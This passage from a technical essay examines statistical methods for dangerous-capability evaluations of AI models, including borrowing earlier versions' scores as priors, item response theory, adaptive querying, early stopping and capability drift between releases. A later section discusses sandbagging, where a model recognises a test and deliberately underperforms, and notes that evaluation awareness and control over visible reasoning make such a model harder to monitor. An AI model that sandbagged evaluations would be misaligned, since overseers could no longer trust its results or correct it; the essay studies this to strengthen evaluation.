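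A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose the more favourable assumptions. The choice of analysis prior matters just as much, because two calculations that are each correct given their priors can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the new version succeeds on 3 of its 10 attempts, three times the threshold rate. Under a flat prior, the probability that it is dangerous is 98%. If the developer counts the earlier version's 2 successes in 100 attempts at full weight, the probability is 2.9% and the model passes.

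The FDA expects sponsors to specify and justify the prior in advance, which prevents them from choosing one after seeing the results but not from choosing an optimistic one beforehand. Under the rule "pass with at most 1 success in 10", fewer than 5% of passes are wrong if the chance of a jump to 20% is below about 12%. A developer could sincerely believe the chance is that low. To rule out a higher chance at the usual 95% confidence level, it would need a record of 24 comparable releases with no jumps, and the same record with one jump would not be enough.

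Arjas and Gasbarra offer a partial answer by using two priors. Regulators approve the prior used to conclude that a drug works, and they set the highest acceptable probability that this conclusion is false. The sponsor uses its own prior to decide when a trial is futile and should stop. Arjas and Gasbarra expect the regulators' prior to be more cautious. In a model evaluation, an outside body would approve the prior for passing a model, and the developer would use its own prior only to decide when further testing is pointless and the model should get the stronger safeguards. An optimistic developer would then waste money on extra attempts but could not pass its model any sooner.

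Drug companies have a regulator that can refuse a prior. AI developers run most dangerous-capability evaluations themselves, so some outside body would first need the authority to refuse their priors.

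## Third alternative to borrowing scores: reuse knowledge of the test questions

Supporters of the fourth position reuse past results only to learn about the test questions, which avoids the argument over who chooses the prior. If nearly every earlier model solved one task and almost none solved another, the evaluator knows that the first is probably easier before the new version attempts either. Only the new version's own answers then count as evidence of what it can do.

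### Item response theory

Exam designers have long separated the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) applies their method, item response theory, to language models. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both on the log-odds scale:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones:

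P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, the model one unit below succeeds only 12% of the time.

The evaluator first estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination from past models' answers (calibration), then uses those estimates to choose questions for a new model (adaptive testing). *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Every model starts with the same ten questions, which give a first estimate of its ability. The evaluator then picks the unused question with the most Fisher information, updates the estimate and repeats. Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows the estimate, and in the two-parameter version it equals a²P(1 − P). A question that the model has a 50% chance of solving is therefore about 13 times as informative as an equally discriminating one that it has a 2% chance of solving.

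Reusing knowledge of the test questions can make a test much shorter. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate on a set of hard tasks, and past results imply that a model at the threshold would solve half of a set of easier tasks. By the one-parameter formula, a harmless model with a 2% success rate on the hard tasks would solve about 16% of the easier ones. The evaluator can then keep both error rates below 5% with 18 attempts at the easier tasks, allowing up to five successes, instead of 89 attempts at the hard ones.

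But those error rates hold only if the gap in difficulty between the easier and harder tasks is the same for the new version. If training has raised the new version's success rate on the hard tasks from 2% to 10% without improving it on the easier ones, it passes 95% of the time. Relying on item response theory alone can therefore mislead an evaluator as badly as relying on an old score.

Frontier models are especially likely to depart from the patterns in earlier models' answers. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this by fitting prediction methods to the weakest 50% or 70% of a group of models, then predicting the scores of the strongest 30% from a tenth of the questions. Every method that relied on the earlier patterns without correcting for errors did worse than averaging the new model's results on a random sample of questions. The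 one method that used the new model's answers to correct its predictions did about as well as that average.

### Why a wrong prediction widens the interval

The correction is easiest to see in the difference estimator. Suppose a bank contains N tasks. Let zᵢ be 1 if the new version solves task i and 0 if it does not, and let p̂ᵢ be the probability of success predicted from past results. The evaluator runs n tasks chosen at random and calculates

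estimate = average of p̂ᵢ over all N tasks + average of (zᵢ − p̂ᵢ) over the n sampled tasks

The first term is the predicted mean. The second is the average error of the predictions on the tasks that the new version attempted. Because the sample is random, the second term is on average equal to the true success rate minus the predicted mean. Adding the two cancels the predicted mean and leaves the true success rate, however bad the predictions were. They affect only the variance:

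variance of the estimate = variance of (zᵢ − p̂ᵢ) across the bank ÷ n

*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point about a wider class of estimators, in which poor predictions lose efficiency but add no bias.

In this example, a bank has 1,000 tasks. The new version can solve 100 of them, which puts it exactly at the 10% threshold. Past results suggest that 100 of the tasks are fairly easy, with an 80% chance that the new version can solve each one, and that the chance is 2% for each of the other 900. In the third row below, these estimates are about right, and the new version can solve 80 of the easy tasks and 20 of the others. In the last row, it can solve none of the supposedly easy tasks and 100 of the others. The evaluator samples 100 tasks with replacement.

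| Predictions | Predicted mean | Average correction | Average estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0% for every task) | 0% | +10 points | 10% | ±5.9 points |
| 2% for every task | 2% | +8 points | 10% | ±5.9 points |
| Right about which tasks are easy | 9.8% | +0.2 points | 10% | ±3.7 points |
| Wrong about which tasks are easy | 9.8% | +0.2 points | 10% | ±7.8 points |

With good predictions, 100 tasks give an estimate as precise as about 250 tasks would without them. Bad predictions reduce that figure to about 56, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore them, but the estimate is still centred on 10%. When a score prior fails, it shifts the estimate. If the new version solves 10 of the 100 sampled tasks and the evaluator adds the earlier version's 2 successes in 100 at half weight, the estimate falls to 7.9% and the margin narrows to about 4.3 points, so the new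 version looks safer and the result looks more certain.

The second row of the table shows that an overall score does not help, because predicting the same 2% for every task shifts all the errors equally and leaves their variance unchanged. Savings come only from knowing how the tasks differ. The no-gain theorem does not rule out these savings, because it applies only to a count of successes on interchangeable attempts.

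### Factorized Active Querying

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (January 2026), the Stanford statisticians Wu, Nair and Candès combine such predictions with adaptive selection. Their method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), has three parts.

The first is a factor model, which resembles item response theory with several abilities in place of one. Each past model i gets a list of numbers uᵢ for its strengths, and each question j gets a list vⱼ for the strengths it calls for. The predicted chance of success is

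p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−uᵢ·vⱼ))

where uᵢ·vⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Questions with similar lists tend to be solved by the same models, so one answer also informs the predictions for related questions. A new model starts with the average strengths of past models, and FAQ updates them after every answer. The question lists stay fixed.

A sampling policy then chooses the next question. Early on it favours questions that should be most informative about the new model's strengths, and later those with uncertain outcomes, in proportion to √(p̂(1 − p̂)). It also spreads a small share of the probability, 5% by default, evenly over the whole bank so that any question can be chosen.

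Because some questions are now likelier to come up than others, the correction has to allow for that. If the policy picks question j with probability qⱼ, that round's estimate is

average of p̂ over the bank + (zⱼ − p̂ⱼ) ÷ (N × qⱼ)

A question with half the usual chance of selection counts double when selected. If every question has the same chance, 1/N, and the predictions stay fixed, the average over all rounds is the difference estimator. FAQ reports that average with a normal-approximation interval. In large samples, a 95% interval contains the model's true success rate on the question bank about 95% of the time, even if the factor model is wrong.

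Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. The two question banks had 12,032 and 9,574 questions. With complete histories, FAQ matched the precision of uniform random sampling with a quarter to a fifth of the queries. On the larger bank, 1,500 FAQ queries were as precise as about 7,500 random ones. The gain over the best rival method was 1.8 to 2.4 times, even though that method was chosen afterwards to favour the rivals. Wu and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 for one run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, so cutting that cost fivefold would save more than $7,000.

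They also tested the method when the history fits badly. At a budget of 7.5% of the smaller bank, the gain over uniform sampling was 5.4 times for the quarter of models that the history predicted best and 2.6 times for the quarter it predicted worst. Coverage (how often the intervals contained the true rate) was between 94.6% and 94.9% in every quarter. With the newest half of the history removed, the gains were 3.3 to 3.6 times. As expected from the difference estimator, poor predictions reduced precision but barely changed coverage.

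These figures exclude the extra queries on other models needed to tune FAQ. The interval is also valid only if the number of queries is fixed in advance, so an evaluator cannot stop when it looks narrow enough. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) built intervals that stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops. In their simulations, the intervals narrowed more slowly when the new model differed from past ones, and choosing questions uniformly at random often did as well as choosing them adaptively.

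### Stopping early without any history

An evaluator with no past results can still save attempts by stopping once the new version's own answers give a precise enough estimate. AISI's optstop, the software that Pilditch presented in August 2026, automates this. It fits a hierarchical model to the answers so far, with tasks in place of model versions, and regularly calculates a 97% credible interval for the average success rate. By default, it stops when that interval is less than five percentage points wide. It also stops repeating an individual task once its result is clear.

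Pilditch tested it in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten repetitions each, or 2,000 planned trials. The software let every trial run and recorded where it would have stopped, so the shortened and full results came from the same answers. It would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, or between 59% and 84% for tasks scored as success or failure. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

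These savings are measured against a generous plan of 2,000 trials. In the setting with a success rate of about 5%, optstop needed 318 trials, which is 84% fewer than that plan but only a fifth fewer than a plan of 400.

Optstop is more cautious when success rates are very low, because a run of failures can narrow the interval before a rare success appears. When estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual width must fall below one percentage point. None of the nine settings triggered this rule. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with an actual success rate of 0.65%. The software stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% when the rule was off, and after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% when it was on. However, that test applied the rule to any estimate below 10%, and an early estimate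 of 2.7% might not have triggered it under the default limit of 1%.

A precision target can require more attempts than an evaluator needs to pass or fail a model, or it can be met without settling the decision. In the simple test with a flat prior, a model that never succeeds would need 68 attempts to narrow the interval to less than five percentage points, or 348 if the extra caution applies, although 29 are enough to pass it under the strict 5% limit. A model with a true success rate of 9% would need about 600 attempts, and the resulting interval might run from 6.5% to 11.5%, which leaves open whether the model is above the 10% threshold.

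A narrow interval also does not limit the risk of false reassurance. The evaluator still needs a passing rule, such as requiring the whole interval to lie below the threshold, and the reliability of that rule depends on the interval's coverage. In Pilditch's simulations with fixed sample sizes, intervals with a nominal coverage of 94% contained the true rate about 80% of the time. If half the misses were too low, the rule would pass about 10% of models at the threshold instead of the intended 3%. The intervals never contained the true rate when it was exactly zero, but this matters less here because an interval that is too high cannot cause a dangerous model to pass.

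An optional setting lets the evaluator centre the prior on a known earlier result, which Pilditch suggests when retesting a model on a familiar benchmark. The default prior is wide enough for 10 to 20 tasks to override a wrong guess in typical conditions. But an evaluator who centres it on an earlier version's score is still borrowing that score, and has to justify that as with any other prior.

### Success rates near zero

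Dangerous-capability evaluations often look for rare successes, and normal-approximation intervals are least reliable there. Suppose the evaluator samples tasks uniformly, predicts a 2% chance of success on each, and sees only failures. Every prediction error is then −2 percentage points, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. This happens even with only ten tasks, although a model at the threshold would fail all ten 35% of the time.

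Longer tests reduce the problem slowly. In the next table, the evaluator uses a one-sided 95% interval and passes the model if the interval's upper end is below 10%. This rule should limit false reassurance to 5%.

| Tasks sampled | Successes allowed | Passes a model at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 20% |
| 61 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 85 | about 6% |

The exact binomial limits, none in 29 and two in 61, avoid this problem but don't use the predictions, so they provide no savings.

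Choosing tasks by their predicted difficulty can make intervals less reliable. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) extended FAQ's estimator to sampling without repeats and tested it on credit card data in which only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. After checking 2.5% of the transactions, the three methods that used predictions to choose transactions produced 95% intervals that contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The researchers suspect that the predictions led the methods to under-sample the cases that mattered most. The initial model had given 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. A sample that misses such cases gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

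A newly acquired dangerous capability could easily produce the same pattern. If no earlier model could do a task, the task's predicted success rate is close to zero, so the sampling policy seldom selects it. If the new version can do it, the evaluator is likely to miss the success and be too confident in the negative result. Selecting more of the sample uniformly helps only partly. In the fraud example, the new estimator already selected half its sample that way, compared with FAQ's default of 5%, and its coverage was still only 65%.

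### Small task sets and new questions

The most expensive evaluations have few tasks. FAQ's smallest budget in the main experiments was about 240 questions, far more than most agent evaluations have. Wu and colleagues regard agent benchmarks as natural targets for their method, but they did not test any because running them at a comparable scale would require much more infrastructure. A guarantee for small samples is possible in principle, but the simplest one is useless because its margin for 1,200 queries is ±157 percentage points, on a quantity that must lie between 0% and 100%.

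Past results are also scarce. FAQ made its largest gains when it had the complete results of about 2,200 models. With only 0.1% of those results, its advantage over rival methods was modest, and that advantage disappeared at the two largest budgets. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, points out that unless public results exist, someone has to pay for many full evaluations before any savings begin. Developers of dangerous-capability tests often keep their questions private, partly to keep the answers out of training data, so they have only their own models' results to learn from.

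New questions have no results from earlier models. Wu and colleagues tried to predict their difficulty by matching the text of each one with similar questions from an older benchmark. This gave at most 1.32 times the precision of uniform sampling, and it still relied on past models' answers to the older questions. A developer with a new private test and results from four or five earlier versions is much closer to this case than to the one with 2,200 models. A random sample of tasks and an exact binomial limit are safer for that developer, though they don't reduce the number of attempts needed.

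## Does an earlier version predict the new one?

Borrowing an earlier version's score makes sense only if training seldom changes the success rate by much. The second and third positions depend on this assumption, because under them a good earlier score is evidence that the new version is harmless. The fourth position needs only the weaker assumption that the tasks that were hardest for earlier models are still the hardest for the new one. Studies of successive models provide some support for the weaker assumption but little for the stronger one.

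### Drift usually goes one way

Old and new control groups in drug trials differ because doctors recruit different patients or care has changed, and the new group can do better or worse than the old one. In the colorectal cancer trials that Kimura and Tamano reanalysed, for example, the control response rate fell sharply. Methods such as Pocock's suit this situation because they centre the new rate on the old one.

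AI developers train each new model to do more than the last, and many of the skills they aim for, such as finding faults in software, also help an attacker. The old success rate is therefore usually too low. Counting the old results pulls the estimate for the new version down, towards a pass, so most of the mistakes that borrowing causes are false reassurances. Over many drug trials, errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. Over a series of upgrades they mostly add up on the same side. (An evaluator can build a trend into the prior, but needs several past versions to estimate it.)

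A later release is not always stronger. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but not as more capable overall than Fable 5, whose system card came out six weeks earlier. A developer with several lines of models has to decide which model counts as the "earlier version": the last release, the last model in the same line, or the strongest model so far.

### A simulation of updated models

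Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, tested whether results from an older version help to rank newer ones. They used eight synthetic models, each with 30 success probabilities, one per question. They drew the probabilities for model i from a Beta(i + 3, 12 − i) distribution, and the models' average success rates ran from 30% to 75%. To imitate an update, they randomly raised or lowered each Beta parameter by 1 and drew 30 new probabilities. Such an update shifts a model's expected success rate by at most about seven percentage points.

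They then ranked the eight updated models using N new trials, where a trial is one attempt at every question. To these they added, at full weight, the results of D trials of the original models, with D from 1 to 16 (30 to 480 old answers per model). They ran 50,000 replicates for each combination of N and D, with new random updates in each replicate.

Hariri and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. About 86% of the updates changed the true ranking, but usually only slightly. The average tau between the old and new rankings was 0.88, so on average fewer than two of the 28 pairs of models swapped places.

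When new trials were few, even one or two old trials brought the estimated ranking closer to the true one than a uniform prior did. As new trials accumulated, the uniform prior caught up. The larger priors, including the one with 16 old trials, then made the ranking less accurate than using no old trials, because they kept pulling it towards the old order. Hariri and colleagues conclude that a prior should nudge the ranking without outweighing the updated models' own results, and they leave practical guidelines for its size to future work.

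This is fair evidence that borrowing can help to rank models when data are scarce, but much weaker evidence that it helps to decide whether a model passes. The simulated updates had no upward trend, so the old results were about as likely to be too high as too low. Also, if all eight models had gained eight percentage points, their ranking would have stayed the same, but that gain would take a model from 2% to the 10% threshold.

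### Remembered verdicts in a working agent

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied real updates to an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. As its developers changed the agent's models, prompts and tools, they repeatedly ran a 519-question benchmark, which took about three hours each time. The study covers 574 runs over 52 days. The first 287 served as history and the other 287 as test cases.

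One way to save work was to skip questions whose answers seemed settled. The method looks at each question's verdicts over the past seven days. If the share of passes is within a small margin ε of 0% or 100%, it doesn't run the question again and reuses the usual verdict. The estimated score is

(passes among the questions run + remembered passes among the others) ÷ 519

A larger ε skips more questions. She and Lin compared the results with those from random sampling, which runs a random subset of the questions and reports their pass rate. The next table compares the two methods at similar cost. Errors are average distances from the full benchmark score, in percentage points.

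| Share of questions run (caching / random) | Error, caching | Error, random | Kendall's tau, caching | Kendall's tau, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 19% | 7.36 | 2.94 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 39% / 39% | 4.62 | 1.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 58% / 58% | 2.48 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 69% / 67% | 1.54 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 79% / 77% | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Reusing verdicts from earlier runs gave less accurate scores than random sampling at every level of cost. At 69% of the full cost, reuse was off by 1.54 points, while random sampling was off by 0.93 at 67%. Even the strictest setting, which skipped only questions with identical verdicts in every recent run, was off by 0.81 points. It skipped about 95 questions, so the error amounts to a net of about four wrong verdicts among them.

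Random sampling misses in both directions, and its errors shrink as the sample grows. Caching can go wrong only on the questions it skips, and there the errors tend to line up. If an update lets the agent solve problems it used to fail, every remembered failure that has become a success lowers the score, and nothing in the new run reveals it. (Part of the error has nothing to do with updates. A question that the agent passes 97% of the time counts as a certain pass.)

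The effect would be far worse in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a harmless model fails nearly every task. Suppose repeated testing showed that the earlier version always failed 98 of 100 tasks and sometimes succeeded at the other two. The caching rule would run the new version on only those two. The new version could score at most 2%, even if it had learned to do the other 98.

Caching did much better at ranking the runs. From about 39% of the full cost upwards, it ordered them more accurately than random sampling did, although its scores were further off. The method rebuilds its cache once a day, so all runs on the same day share the same cached verdicts, and a wrong verdict shifts all their scores together. It still runs the questions whose verdicts vary, and these distinguish one run from another. An accurate ranking is useful to a developer choosing between two configurations,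 but an evaluator with a fixed threshold needs an accurate score.

The agent was also a favourable case for reusing old results, since She and Lin describe it as fairly mature, with limited change from day to day. They recommend recalibrating after any material change to the models, prompts or tools, and a new frontier model is a bigger change than most of these. They did not test decisions at a release threshold, so the study does not show how often caching would have passed an agent that should have failed.

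Information about the questions stayed useful for longer than the old verdicts did. She and Lin used the history to choose a fixed set of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty. They applied a set of 200, without recalibration, to 299 runs of five other families of agents. Estimates based on item response theory had an average error of 1.47 points, against 1.86 for random sampling. Caching used nearly the same resources but was off by 4.62 points, even on the agent it had tracked from the start. All the agents came from one organisation and were tested on one benchmark, but the comparison favours the fourth position over any method that reuses old scores.

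### How fast frontier models change

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures progress with the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon roughly triples between versions released six months apart.

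To see what that does to a success rate, one can use the kind of curve that METR fits, in which

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^k

and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, tripling the horizon triples the odds. A model that succeeded on 2% of tasks would reach about 6% after six months, and a model at 5% would reach about 14%, which is over the 10% threshold.

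Shorter gaps between versions also matter when the old score is uncertain. After 2 successes in 100 attempts, the earlier version's true rate could be as high as 6.2%. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are twelve weeks apart. At METR's pace, the odds of success grow by a factor of 1.7 in twelve weeks, which would raise a 6.2% rate to 10.1%.

The same arithmetic can be used to check the discount factor. In the running example, a discount of 0.5 implied that a typical change between versions would double or halve the odds, with rises and falls equally likely. An evaluator who gives half weight to a six-month-old score is therefore assuming only about a 5% chance of a rise at least as large as the average over six months.

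These conversions are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily outside that range. A tenfold rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A threefold rise in horizon may change the success rate on a given test a lot or very little.

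The average rate of progress is also a poor guide to any single step. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours, with Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later and had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is an increase by a factor of 2.4, while the long-run trend at the time, a doubling about every seven months, would have predicted a factor of about 1.3. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true step could have been almost nothing or more than tenfold. David Rein of METR, quoted in Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few were left to measure its limit.

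The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error.

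The trend is much more doubtful outside METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's figures with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models on such tasks.

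Cyber evaluations often have this property, and METR's suite already contains cybersecurity tasks, so the pace of improvement on that suite is a reasonable first guess for them. Laboratory work in biology is harder to check, and models may improve at it more slowly. An evaluator who wants to use an earlier version's biology results would need figures on drift between versions from biology tests, and can't substitute figures from software, whether reassuring or alarming.

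### Jumps in the 2026 system cards

System cards show that one predecessor can predict a new model's results much better than another. On exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists scores on one such test, ExploitBench, of 78% for Mythos 5, 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8.

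The new model's odds of success were 1.6 times as high as Mythos Preview's. They were 5.3 times as high as Opus 4.8's, although Anthropic dated the two system cards only twelve days apart. An evaluator who had borrowed from the most recent release would have faced almost the same increase in odds as a model going from 2% to the 10% threshold.

A similar thing happened later in the year. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, and substantially outperformed Opus 5, the more recent of the two predecessors, on almost all the cyber tests in the system card. Borrowing results from an earlier model in the same line looks much safer than borrowing from the most recent release, though two comparisons from one developer aren't enough to establish how often capabilities jump sharply within a line.

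For biology, verdicts are easier to find than numbers. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, as it later did Mythos 5.1. The verdict did not change, but the margin below the higher threshold seems to have narrowed. Anthropic called the decision on that threshold for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it expressed some uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 as well. Successive models can receive the same verdict while each comes closer to the threshold, and a method that borrows only verdicts would miss this.

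On automated AI research, Anthropic found both Mythos models well below its human staff and improving in line with existing trends. The trend correctly predicted continued improvement, so an evaluator who uses it should centre the prior for each new version above the previous version's score.

Borrowing looks more promising between checkpoints of one model than between separate releases. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted a capability index that METR had published for unnamed Anthropic models. Two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public models, and the user took each matching pair to be checkpoints of one pre-trained model. The models in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the index's trend of 29 points a year. This is weak evidence because the pairs were inferred from matching dates.

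The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had more visibly different results, with 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts each at the first simulated attack. If the checkpoints were equally able, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 37% of the time, so these results don't show whether their abilities differ. Only the newer checkpoint completed the second simulation, and borrowing the older checkpoint's score would hide that kind of change.

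### When the test changes as well

All these comparisons assume that old and new scores measure the same thing, but often they don't, because evaluators keep improving their methods. For each new model, METR first uses a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. It then runs the model six times on each task, checks whether the token budget was large enough, and looks for runs in which the model succeeded by cheating.

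If last year's scaffold was poor, the old score understates what the old model could do, and borrowing it makes the new version look safer than it is. Rerunning the earlier version with the new tools would correct this, but it uses up attempts, which borrowing was supposed to save. The reruns may still be cheap if the older model costs less to run.

Safeguards can cause a larger mismatch. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. An evaluator who used Fable 5's cyber score as a prior for an unrestricted successor would in effect be using the score of an older and much weaker model. Scores should come from versions with comparable safeguards, or from "helpful-only" versions that have none.

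The tasks change too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and that the changes in models' estimated horizons came mainly from revised tasks and from noise between runs. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Changes in the analysis can also move a score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the horizon listed for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 first reported, and that METR logged a correction to its statistical method in March 2026. A gap of that size between two versions could easily be mistaken for drift.

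A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. In an evaluation of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated. Tests that are too hard are more dangerous when borrowing from earlier versions' results. If several versions in a row score zero, their scores agree perfectly even while the models improve, and the agreement looks like evidence that nothing has changed.

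Leaked questions, by contrast, raise scores. Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data could include the answers to any test published before then. A leak makes the new version look more capable than it is, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than false reassurance. Replacing leaked questions with new ones avoids this, but then the old and new scores come from different tests.

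A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, and this awareness did not always show in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. However, Anthropic also reports that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

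Dynamic borrowing does not protect against a model that deliberately underperforms, because it gives old results less weight only when they disagree with new ones. A new scaffold or a leaked question tends to raise the new score, so the method borrows less, and at worst the evaluator wastes some attempts. If the new model holds back, its low scores resemble those of its harmless predecessor, so the method gives the old results more weight, just as it would if the model could not do the tasks.

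## What happens over a series of releases

A developer that borrows from an earlier version's results once will probably do so again. Each version's result then helps set the prior for the next, so a single prior may contain evidence from many earlier versions, along with any mistakes about them.

### Chained borrowing and its lag

Suppose every version gets n attempts, and the evaluator multiplies all the accumulated evidence by the discount factor a0 before adding the new attempts. After version t, the evidence is worth

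E(t) = n + a0 × E(t − 1)

attempts. Over many releases E stops changing, so E = n + a0 × E and

E = n/(1 − a0), of which the prior supplies a0·n/(1 − a0)

*Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the same limit for data that arrive in equal batches. With n = 50 and a0 = 0.5, the limit is 100 attempts: 50 new ones, 25 from the previous version, 12.5 from the one before that, and so on. The prior is worth 50 of these, twice the 25 that giving the previous version half weight would suggest. With a0 = 0.9, the prior is worth 450 attempts, nine times the number in the new test.

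This evidence is out of date by a0/(1 − a0) releases on average, which is one release at a0 = 0.5 and nine at 0.9. If the true success rate rises by d percentage points per release, the pooled rate is too low by d × a0/(1 − a0) percentage points.

The harm from the lag depends on how fast the rate rises. In the next table, the current version has just reached the 10% threshold and gets 50 attempts. It passes if the posterior probability of a rate below 10% exceeds 0.95. All versions before the rise had a true rate of 2%, a0 is 0.5, and every earlier version's observed success rate equalled its true rate.

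| How the rate reached 10% | Borrowed successes (in 50) | Successes allowed | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any route, no borrowing | none borrowed | 1 | 3.4% |
| One point per release | 4.0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Two points per release | 3.1 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Four points per release | 2.0 | 2 | 11% |
| A single jump from 2% | 1.0 | 3 | 25% |

A slow rise does no harm, because the recent versions' own scores are already worrying. A fast one leaves a reassuring history behind it.

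The chain also makes a mistake easier to repeat. Suppose the version that jumped to 10% passes because it happened to succeed unusually rarely, and the next version is also at 10%. The first version's low score is now part of the prior, so the next version passes about 18% of the time, compared with 3.4% without borrowing.

Dynamic borrowing shortens the lag if the change is large enough to detect. Masegosa and colleagues simulated batches of 100 observations whose true rate jumped from 20% to 50% and later to 80%. Ordinary updating, with no discount, produced a running average that never caught up with the true rate. A fixed discount of 0.9 needs about seven batches to cover half the distance after a jump. Their adaptive method, which estimates the discount from each new batch, followed the true rate almost exactly. However, a rise from 2% to 10% is much harder to detect in ten observations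 than a 30-point jump is in 100. On one of their real datasets, where the drift was steady and limited, the fixed discount of 0.9 did better than the adaptive method.

Moderate changes between versions are the hardest to handle. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (2025) simulated trials that borrow data from old control patients. As the new control rate moved above the old one, the type I error rate of dynamic borrowing methods first rose, then fell once the conflict was large enough to stop the borrowing. A developer whose models improve moderately with each release could stay in the range where the error rate is high for a long time.

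A related problem arises when evaluators compare each version only with the one before it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied "bio-creep", the gradual decline that can occur when each new product is allowed to be slightly worse than its predecessor. In one simulation, each update to a diagnostic program lost 2.5 points on one measure of accuracy and gained 1.25 on another, and the two measures switched roles with each update. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version ended with a program significantly worse on both measures. Policies that compared each update with every approved version prevented this.

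In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a rule that a new version may score at most three percentage points above its predecessor would allow successive versions to score 2%, 5%, 8% and 11%. A fixed threshold limits the total increase.

### Error over repeated decisions

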